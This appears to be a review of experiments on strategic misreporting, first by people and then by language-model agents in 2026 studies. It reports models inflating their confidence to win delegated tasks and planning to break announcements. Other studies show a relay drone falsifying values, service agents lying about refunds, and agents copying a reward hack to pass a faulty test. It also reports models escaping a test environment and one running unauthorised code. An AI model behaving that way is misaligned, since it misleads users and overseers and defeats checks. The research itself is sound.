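A sender who tells the truth while expecting disbelief may be trying to deceive, but, as Sutter acknowledges, someone committed to telling the truth would do the same when facing a suspicious receiver. To find out what senders intended, Sutter had teams play the game and recorded their discussions on video. The vast majority of teams that sent the true message intended to deceive the receiving team. This supports Sutter's interpretation of most such senders as deceptive, although team discussion might encourage more strategic thinking.

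### Limited reasoning or a dislike of lying?

Cai and Wang's senders may have been unusually truthful because they disliked lying. In the lying-cost models described earlier, senders also reveal more than cheap talk allows, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Gneezy's 2005 experiments showed that this dislike is real, since people avoided some profitable lies even when they would have chosen the same outcome if it required no lie. But it is hard to tell how much of the truthfulness in a strategic game the dislike explains.

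Senders' dislike of lying cannot explain the readers' behaviour by itself. If readers had allowed for it correctly, they would have done at least as well as by ignoring the reports. Cai and Wang's readers did worse than that at a bias of 4, so some of them must have misjudged the senders. This result does not explain why some senders told the truth.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. In it, 240 students in Hong Kong played one game of reporting a fact and another of announcing an intention. They also reported the lower of two dice for money, with nobody to mislead. Every student had an incentive to report six in the dice task, so a lower report was a sign of some reluctance to lie. If the same reluctance explained honesty in the two games, students who were honest about the dice should have been honest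 in the games too.

In the main version, 160 of the students played the first two games in teams of two. Before choosing, each teammate predicted what the other side would do, suggested a choice and explained it in writing. Each then chose separately, and the computer used one of the two choices at random. This gave both teammates a reason to explain their thinking honestly.

Overcommunication occurred in the game about facts, where receivers averaged 57.6 points, compared with 50 in equilibrium. Most senders responded optimally to what they said they expected, but those expectations rarely matched the equilibrium. Honesty about the dice did little to predict honesty in either game. To test whether students cared about their opponents' earnings, Lafky and colleagues told them whether the current round would count towards their opponents' pay, and this made no difference. They conclude that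 differences in strategic thinking are the main cause of overcommunication. They also cite a 2016 study by Wood, which estimated the effects of limited reasoning and honesty together and also found that limited reasoning mattered more.

The finding that truthful messages were usually also best responses is weaker evidence than it first appears. In the game about facts, the state was blue or green, and senders could say "blue", "green" or "either". Against a reader who takes messages literally, a selfish sender earns most by saying "blue" when the state is blue and "either" when it is green. Both messages are true, so a sender who disliked lying would send them too. The comparison with the dice task and the written explanations are better evidence. Even so, 43% of messages in the green state were "blue", which is hard to attribute to a strong dislike of lying.

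A stable dislike of lying would keep reports informative as agents gain experience, but honesty that depends on simple guesses about the other side should fade as those guesses improve. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private biases competed to influence one receiver. The senders exaggerated from the start, though less than in equilibrium, and exaggerated more as the experiment went on. This fits limited reasoning better than a stable dislike of lying, but Cai and Wang's subjects did not change their behavior over 31 rounds, so experience alone may not be enough to make people reason further ahead.

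## What do language models do when misreporting would pay?

It is hard to predict from theory or from experiments with people how language models will report, because they learn from human writing and developers also train many of them to be honest. Several studies from 2026 tested them directly by giving them a payoff that honest reporting might not maximise. More capable models have appeared since, and the results depend on the prompts, so they show what the tested models tended to do under particular instructions, not the limits of their ability.

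### Reporting the truth plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the true state, its bias and its payoff rule, and asked it for one short message to the reader. They tested biases from 0 to 0.12, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and collected 39,569 messages.

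Left to themselves, the models typically sent a single number equal to the true state plus the bias, such as 0.42 for a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12. They did not use the intervals that the theory predicts. With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

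The reader was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages after the model had sent them. It estimated which state each message usually indicated, so it could correct for a constant exaggeration. The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. The information score is 1 if the reader can always identify which twentieth of the scale the state is in, and 0 if the messages give no information about the state.

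| Bias | Information score, models | Information score, equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) | Sender's loss, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

(The information scores leave out Llama-3.3-70B, because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.)

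The models' losses are close to *b*², which is what a sender loses when the reader knows the state, so exaggerating gained them nothing. The information score falls as the bias grows. Adding a constant destroys almost no information by itself, so the fall suggests that the models followed the simple rule less consistently at larger biases.

It is debatable whether these messages were lies. A bare "0.42" could be a false claim that the state is 0.42, or a suggestion that the reader choose 0.42, which would be open about what the sender wants. The prompts did not specify which meaning the reader would assume.

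### Why playing the equilibrium did not pay

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has and checked whether each message named one of the correct intervals. As a control, they asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. A model that merely follows instructions would produce the impossible number, while one that works out the equilibrium might notice the mistake.

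| Model | Named a correct interval when given the right number | Named a correct interval when given the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four positive biases. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash often overrode the wrong number and gave the true intervals. This doesn't prove it derived them, because the formula is standard and was probably in its training data.

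These figures come from the text of the messages. The study's original program for interpreting messages read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5 appear to distinguish only two intervals when most of its messages stated the correct seven-interval division. The researchers found the error by reading the raw messages.

Telling the models the number of intervals increased their own losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. This can happen because an equilibrium strategy is a best response only to a reader that interprets messages as the equilibrium requires, even if the sender changes its strategy.

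The reader in this study instead adapted to the sender's strategy. The sender's loss against such a reader is always *b*² plus the reader's loss, so the sender does best by letting the reader learn the state exactly. Reporting the truth, the truth plus 0.12 or the truth plus 0.24 would lead to the same loss, as long as the reader had learned which one the sender was using.

A sender could gain by exaggerating further after the reader had settled on how much to discount its messages. The benchmark never gave models this opportunity, because it fitted the reader to the same messages the reader was interpreting.

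The study therefore cannot show whether these models would be vague, or exaggerate further, if that increased their payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would test this next. The messages also don't show what the models expected of the reader. A level-1 sender adds exactly the bias because it expects a naive reader, but a model could also arrive at that number by stating its preferred action. Misunderstanding the game is a less likely explanation for the reasoning models, which answered correctly in 41 of 45 cases when asked separately what the reader and the sender each wanted. The other four models did so in 39 of 60.

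### Claiming confidence to get the work

In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an agent can gain from false reports, and the user's response to a report depends on the agent's reputation. The user either does a task or delegates it to the agent, and success is worth 1 to the user. Doing the task always works but takes effort valued at 0.50. Delegating costs a fee of 0.10 and may fail, so the user does better by delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

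The agent knows whether a task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It reports either high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of tasks are easy for it) or less able (20% are). The user sees how well the agent performs only if they delegate the task, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence to avoid getting the task.

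Arghal and colleagues solved a two-round version and showed that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If all strategic agents were honest, high confidence would always mean an easy task, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

How often it does so in equilibrium depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it always claims high confidence. If a single failure would cost it the second fee, it has to weigh the two fees. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − *δ* the weight on the second. A false claim wins the first fee but has an 85% chance of losing the second, so it pays when

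*δ* > 0.85(1 − *δ*), or *δ* > 0.46.

Below that threshold, the agent makes false claims on only some of its hard tasks. (There are also equilibria in which a strategic agent hides easy tasks by reporting low confidence, but only if the user thinks that most agents are strategic.)

Arghal and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They told it that it was strategic and able, gave it its true chance of success, and instructed it to maximise its total payoff. They varied its reputation and the weight *δ* across 4,000 trials. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. When the only equilibrium was to claim high confidence on every hard task, the model made that claim 72% of the time.

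This restraint seems to come from misjudging the user rather than from a dislike of lying. The researchers also asked the model what payoff it expected from each report, and when the two figures differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. But its figures implied that the user would delegate after 68% of high-confidence reports, when in fact the user always would. When its reputation was secure enough to guarantee the second fee, the model expected only 44% of that fee on average.

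As a result, the model behaved as if its reputation were fragile even when it was secure. Its rate of false claims rose by 16 percentage points as *δ* passed 0.46, although an agent with a secure reputation has no reason to change its behaviour there. When Arghal and colleagues applied the theory's decision rule to the model's stated expectations about the second round, they got a rise of 17 points. A model's stated expectations may not be what produced its choice, but this close match is evidence that they mattered. If they did, a model that understood the user better would have made more false claims.

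The same model also exaggerated when it had to estimate its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions once outside the game and once inside it. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside. Its confidence was also less useful inside the game for telling right answers from wrong ones. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside.

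### What the false confidence costs the user

A user who knows how often the agent makes false claims can allow for them, but this recovers only part of the loss. Suppose agents of both abilities report as the model did. High confidence from an able agent then means a 76% chance of success, so the user should still delegate. From a less able agent, it means a 36% chance, compared with 85% if the agent were honest. The user should then do every task themselves, because they can't tell which are the easy ones that the agent would probably have completed for a small fee.

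Arghal and colleagues estimated the loss across all the reputations they tested as a share of the gains from delegation (how much better off a user is with an honest agent than with no agent). A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of these gains. A user who knows the agent's reporting habits and responds optimally still loses about 48%, or 71% as much. When all the agents are strategic, a user who takes reports at face value is better off without them unless at least 64% of them are able.

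These estimates depend on the costs and probabilities that the researchers chose, and on applying one model's behaviour to a whole population of strategic agents. The model had also been told that it was strategic, so its rate of false claims doesn't show how often it would exaggerate without that instruction.

### Breaking promises that someone else made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models keep promises when breaking them would increase their payout. They used nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. Each played six well-known games in groups of three to five, where it was the only real model in the group. The researchers told the model to maximise its payout, told it what it and the others had promised, and then asked what it would actually do.

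On average, the models broke 56.6% of these promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, at 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash the most, at 68%.

These rates depend heavily on the games. In one of them, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. In a group of five, a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays $1.20 more. Each diner is therefore better off ordering the expensive dish, even though they would each come out $3 ahead if they all ordered the cheap dish and $2 ahead if they all ordered the expensive one.

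A model that always ordered the expensive dish, whatever it had promised, would break every promise to order the cheap one, which is half of all the promises. GPT-5 broke exactly 50%. In another game, players choose how many of five tokens to contribute to a shared pool, and contributing nothing always earns the most. A model that never contributed would break five promises in six, or 83%, and GPT-5 broke 83%. We would expect both rates if GPT-5's promises had no influence on its choices. Different games could have produced a much higher or lower average.

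At least some of the models were sensitive to the consequences for others. The models took 73% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise when doing so would not harm the group, but only 38% when it would.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken promises. Most models usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise. The researchers conclude that this looks more like maximising a payoff without reflection than deliberate deception. However, the models had not made the promises themselves, and the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so it is not surprising that they rarely mentioned the promises.

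### Planning to break one's word

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and say. The agents then made their announcements one after another, and each chose its action. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

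When every player was the same model, that model could be honest in one game and break its word almost every time in another. GPT-5.2 acted against 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 15% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in that game, but acted against 62% of its announcements in a game where one player has to volunteer to bear a cost or all of them lose. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99% depending on the game.

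In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements followed a private plan to say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. The design may have encouraged planned lies, because the researchers asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, then showed it the plan again before it acted. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's choice.

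Agents that broke their word were not always being selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agents announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one, which left them with $2 each. The Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and they averaged $2.99 each.

Some groups became more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% in every round. In the token game, both models broke nearly every announcement at first and fewer than one in ten by the end. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 agents became less honest, and the share of announcements they broke rose from 10% to more than a third.

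Agents' announcements can become more honest without the agents becoming more cooperative. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma, about 90% of first-round announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, all the agents truthfully announced that they would order the expensive one. They had ordered it in every round, earning $2 each time. The false promises had gained them nothing, because none of the others responded by ordering the cheap meal.

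A single Llama agent did much worse among such agents. It earned $0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned $2.37 each, and only $0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned $2.62 each. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute them to Llama treating the others' promises to order cheap as commitments and ordering cheap too, while the others treated announcements as non-binding.

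The all-Llama groups cast some doubt on this explanation, because their members all announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. But it did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the other announcements, earning $0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and losing $0.10 among Claude agents. This suggests that the announcements influenced it at least somewhat.

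### Misreporting by an agent that passes on information

An agent can misreport facts it relays to others as well as facts about itself. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones exploring a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator gave the first drone a list of four cells and their true values. The first drone reported the list to the second, which had no other source of information. The second drone then chose a cell, and the first chose from those left. Both had instructions to put the team's total score first and their own second.

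Over eight runs of four rounds, the first drone misreported 72 of the 128 values, or 56%. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 75% across runs. Most often, it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In one round, for example, it swapped the values of the two best cells. The second drone took the cell reported as 2, which was really worth 1, and left the first drone the cell worth 2. The team scored 3 points, the same as if the first drone had told the truth, so the lie served the drone's secondary goal without conflicting with its main one.

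Some of the false values could still be mistakes. All eight runs used the same incentives, so we can't compare the relay with one that had nothing to gain. Agents can also distort information without conflicting incentives. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents in turn converted a technical report into an advertisement, and each saw only what the previous one had written. The researchers counted 61 distortions across 15 trials, including 32 omissions and 24 exaggerations. But copying four numbers is much easier than rewriting a report, and the drone's most common changes could steer its partner away from the best cell.

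In the run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the second drone showed no sign of suspicion. In all four rounds it chose the cell with the highest reported value, which was always 2. Each time that cell was really worth 1, and another cell on the list was worth 2.

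## Do language models expect misreporting and correct for it well?

A reader that should discount a report can fail in three ways. It may have no clear expectation about the sender, it may not act on the expectation it has, or its expectation may be wrong. For example, a scheduler that subtracts nothing from padded requests might not expect any padding, or might expect 20 units and not act on that. In the confidence game described above, gpt-oss-120b mostly failed in the third way, because it expected the user to be more suspicious than the user was.

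Most experiments that separate prediction from response use games without messages. They test whether a model can predict another agent's choice and respond well to it. Correcting well for misreporting also requires this ability, but a model that has it might still take reports at face value.

### Acting on a stated expectation

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on three games. In the first, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, the next step gives 15, and the equilibrium is 0. Each step is one level in level-k reasoning. In the second game,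 two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. The third game is a table of payoffs with no story, so that models cannot rely on published discussions of it.

When the prompt stated how many steps ahead the opponent would think, most of the models could find the best response, even when that number was high. Reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Many of the errors in the number game were arithmetic mistakes, and accepting answers within 10% of the correct one, instead of 5%, often raised the scores considerably.

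When the prompt did not specify how the opponent would reason, most models stopped at level 3 or 4, although many could go much further. They may have stopped there because they expected their opponents to stop early. In 37% of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking reasoned past the number it finally chose and then came back to it.

The models did less well when the best strategy was to be unpredictable. In the shekel game, an opponent that can predict a player's request can usually undercut it, so in equilibrium players randomize their requests. But the models kept choosing the same one or two amounts. A model that was this predictable when defending Calais or Normandy in Crawford's invasion game would be easy to beat.

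### Working out the expectation from past behaviour

A reader rarely has a description of how the sender reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) compared models that had such a description with models that had to infer the opponent's level of reasoning from 30 of its past choices. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their opponents thought between zero and nine steps ahead.

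They also designed the four games so that almost every level of reasoning leads to a different choice. In their version of the shekel game, players request between 50 and 70, and the largest bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other. An opponent that doesn't reason about others requests 70, a level-1 opponent requests 68 and a level-2 opponent requests 66, so a model facing a level-2 opponent should request 64. The table shows how often the four models made exactly the right choice. The second column is for the records of past choices with the least random variation.

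| Game | Prompt describes the opponent's level | Model infers it from 30 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified shekel game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player version of the shekel game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Two players claim shares of a total | 49–88% | under 3% |

Sonnet 4.6 had all the lowest figures in the first column. Against the more sophisticated opponents, it calculated each best response correctly but usually stopped one step short. With past choices, success depended heavily on the game. Most wrong answers in the auction were one step off, but those in the game of claims were much further off.

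When the opponent did not reason at all, the models correctly stated what it would choose, but then mistakenly responded as if it thought several steps ahead. A model that treated reports this way would recognise an honest sender and still discount its report.

Still, this is an improvement on 2023, when *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* found that models could not learn many simple patterns in an opponent's rock-paper-scissors play. But the opponents in the newer experiment never changed level, whereas a sender may change its reports once it notices that the receiver is discounting them.

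### Do models revise their expectations during a game?

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that they do not, at least for Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four played ten rounds of a version of the token game described earlier. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less over time. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every size.

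This is weak evidence that the models failed to update, because each one played with other models whose contributions were not falling either, so it saw no decline to respond to. In a separate test, Teo told models in the prompt how much the others contributed on average, and the largest model did respond to this information. It gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the others, much as people do, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave only 0.1 to 0.2 more.

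Teo's test of the final round is more convincing. Contributing in that round cannot influence anyone later, and people usually contribute less in it. The largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, even when told in the prompt that the round was the last. However, Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round, so Teo's result may hold only for smaller or older models.

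### Are the expectations right?

Models expect different play from different opponents. In the number game, all eight models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested most often chose a number between level 2 and level 4 when the prompt said they were playing humans. Against language models, five chose the equilibrium number, and against copies of themselves, all eight did.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, found the same pattern in a larger test of the two-thirds game, with 28 models and 50 trials per model for each type of opponent. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, either didn't clearly distinguish between opponents or did so inconsistently. For the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AI models and "AI models like you". Kim interprets this as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the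 models could have recalled that people guess well above 0 and that perfectly rational players guess 0, since the prompt named the game and researchers have published results on it for decades.

The models expected people to reason slightly further than they actually had. In the classic experiment that Teo uses as a benchmark, people's guesses averaged about 37, so the best guess would have been about 24. The models' guess of 20 would be best if the average were 30. The models also overestimated each other's reasoning. The 21 models' guesses against other AIs averaged 5.4, so the best guess in a group of these models would be 3.6 rather than 0.

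Both errors are small, and both come from overestimating how sophisticated others are. A reader that made the same error about senders would correct for more exaggeration than their messages contained. But neither experiment included messages, and models that receive messages often correct too little.

### When another agent's signal turns out to be false

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) has four models play a stag hunt. Each announces one word to the others and then hunts either stag or hare. Hunting hare always earns 3 points. Hunting stag earns 10 if all four do it and nothing otherwise, so it has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others will hunt stag is above 30%. One of the four was instructed to announce "stag" every time and then hunt hare, either always or half the time. The table shows how often the other players hunted stag in each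 of five rounds, averaged over 20 games.

| The false signaller | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Almost all the models trusted the first announcements. When the false signaller always hunted hare, the best response was to stop hunting stag as soon as this became clear. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, but Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.3 usually did not. The models that switched earned 2.42 points per round, while those that kept trying to hunt stag earned 0.45. A player who lost the first round and hunted hare afterwards would earn about as much as the models that switched.

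Switching to hare is harder to judge when the false signaller hunts hare only half the time. If the three other players always hunted stag, they would average 5 points each, more than they would get from hare, but they actually averaged 2.37. For each of them, hunting stag has a higher expected score than hunting hare only if there is more than a 60% chance that both of the others will hunt stag. Each hunted stag only about half the time in the later rounds, so that chance was probably much lower. If so, giving up on stag was the right choice for each player, even though all three would have gained by trusting each other. The drop in cooperation therefore doesn't show whether the models wrongly suspected their honest partners or correctly predicted that those partners would give up.

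Models also judge a message by what its sender has just done. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten rounds of four simple games. Without messages, the models changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each could send a sentence before acting, they changed it 18.9% of the time, and both players chose the cooperative action more often.

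The researchers then replaced the messages in recorded games. When the partner had just cooperated, a self-interested message made Gemma 2 about 12 percentage points more likely to change its action than a message about mutual benefit did. When the partner had not cooperated, the self-interested message made it about 24 points less likely to change. But trust explains only part of the messages' effect. Unrelated text steadied the next choice of another model, Falcon 3, about as much as the partner's real message did.

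### Following advice that the model rates as harmful

In more realistic tasks, some models follow bad advice even though they can recognise it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing the best deal among listings that included a scam, and choosing which code change to accept. GPT-5, which had the right answer, sent them suggestions. The researchers told it to help in some runs and to mislead in others. The six models were told only that the suggestions came from an external advisor.

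Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. At these rates, having an advisor improves an agent's average success as long as fewer than about a third of advisors are malicious. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 points on website tasks but only 10 on code tasks, although there were just four website tasks and ten code tasks.

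In a further test, Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the value of the advised action from −1 to 1 before taking it. For every model, the average rating was below zero for malicious advice and above zero for good advice. The models could tell the two apart on average, so the problem seems to lie largely in acting on that judgement. In the confidence game, gpt-oss-120b failed in the opposite way, because its choices followed from its expectations but the expectations were wrong. Robinson and colleagues propose a separate program that collects the ratings, estimates how useful the advisor is, and decides whether the agent should listen. The program brought performance under malicious advice back towards the level without advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

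They also describe a real case of misplaced trust from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and communicated through an improvised message board. One model had reasoned that it should not harm systems outside the test. When another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and ran unauthorised code.

Models are better at discounting biased claims when the sender's motive is obvious. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, measured how closely models' trust in speakers with known incentives matched that of an ideally rational listener. The correlation was above 0.9 in controlled tests but below 0.2 for sponsored YouTube content. Prompting the models to think about motives raised the YouTube correlation only to 0.31.

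### What the reader's initial trust changes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varies how much a customer trusts a customer-service agent at the start. Eighteen models played the agent, whose employer would save money by refusing customers something they were owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the agent knew what the customer was owed. A separate model played the customer, starting with low, medium or high trust. A customer with low trust was more likely to check the company's policy and challenge what the agent said.

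Nobody told the agents to lie, but on average they made false claims in about a quarter of these cases, whatever the customer's initial trust. The benchmark never showed agents this trust level, so they could only infer it from the customer's replies. Trust mattered much more to the outcome of a lie. Among the 11 models that lied most, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 18% with low-trust customers to 58% with high-trust ones, and the share that customers detected fell from 72% to 32%.

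These figures show how much a reader can gain by checking claims instead of just discounting them. A customer who checks the policy can accept a true statement in full and reject a false one, while a customer who discounts gives less weight to both. The figures don't measure how trusting language models naturally are, because the researchers set the customer's trust and decided how it would change behaviour.

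In the benchmark, high-trust customers' trust in GPT-5.4-mini fell by 0.27 on average, even though the judge found no lies by it in the cases where customers were owed something. Their trust in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lied in more than half of those cases, fell by 0.64. The fall for GPT-5.4-mini may not show unfair suspicion of an honest agent, because the trust score also covers cases in which the agent was right to refuse. GPT-5.4-mini could have made false claims in those cases, and the lying rate does not count them. The fall also depends on a rule that the researchers wrote.

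### Do warnings make models distrust honest agents?

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) provides the closest test of a warning. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 models each started with a number between 0 and 50 and had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. They had no stake in which one they chose. Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. With the warning, groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long.

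This suggests that suspicion alone can prevent honest agents from agreeing. However, the prompt without the warning stated that all the agents were honest, so the gap of 16 percentage points could come from the warning, the reassurance or both. The experiment also measured whether groups agreed, not how much each agent believed what the others told it.

El Mir and colleagues found a larger effect from telling models that they would not see every announcement. In some stag hunts without a false signaller, each model saw the announcements of only two of the other three players. All four hunted stag in only 5% of rounds when the prompt described this restriction, but in every round when the researchers applied it without mentioning it. They suggest that the difference came from uncertainty about what the unseen player would do.

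The version that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players, so a model might not have known that anyone was missing. The change in wording alone raised cooperation from 70% to 100% when everyone could see every announcement. In any case, these models were responding to a message they could not see, which is different from doubting one they had received.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with the prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt that allowed messages also included a statement that they were not binding and an instruction to interpret them cautiously. Messages still made play steadier in most cases. But no version allowed messages without the caution, so the experiment can't show what effect the caution had.

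None of these studies changes only whether a model is warned that some peers may lie, then measures how much weight it gives to an honest peer's report. Wu and colleagues told models about a speaker's motives, but did not test whether this changed how much the models trusted other, honest speakers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave their senders a known bias, but the reader was a statistical program rather than a language model. We therefore don't know whether a language model that expects one inflated report in ten would subtract 2 units, 20 units or nothing from each request.

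## Does distortion spread through populations of AI agents?

A group of agents can become less honest for at least four reasons. Agents may misreport as a best response to the misreporting they expect from others, like the well-meaning agents that padded their requests to offset a shared discount. They may imitate what they see others do. They may infer from others' behaviour that the rules permit a practice. Or they may misreport without influencing each other because they share a flaw, as copies of the same model often do.

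Researchers can separate best response from the other three by varying only what they tell an agent about the others' honesty, keeping the incentives and the observed behaviour fixed, and recording what the agent then believes. Suppose an agent needs and wants exactly 50 units of computing time. The researchers tell it that either one in ten or nine in ten of the other agents pad their requests by 20 units, but don't show it any requests. If it expects the scheduler to subtract the average padding from everyone, it should ask for 52 units in the first case and 68 in the second. An agent that only imitates has seen nothing to copy, and an agent with a fixed flaw pads by the same amount in both cases.

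An agent that takes "nine in ten" as permission is harder to identify, because it may also ask for more. One way to detect it is to also tell the agent that the scheduler will take this request at face value. The best response is then 50 whatever the others do, so an agent that still pads more when it hears that others pad is not offsetting a discount. Recording the agent's beliefs matters because its report should be the best response to what it believes, which may not be what the researchers told it.

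None of the experiments below meets all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Cheating through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to give up and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent that cheated made its code return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. This hides the fault from anyone who relies on the result, though it isn't quite a misreport.

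Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. A single accepted cheat also raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

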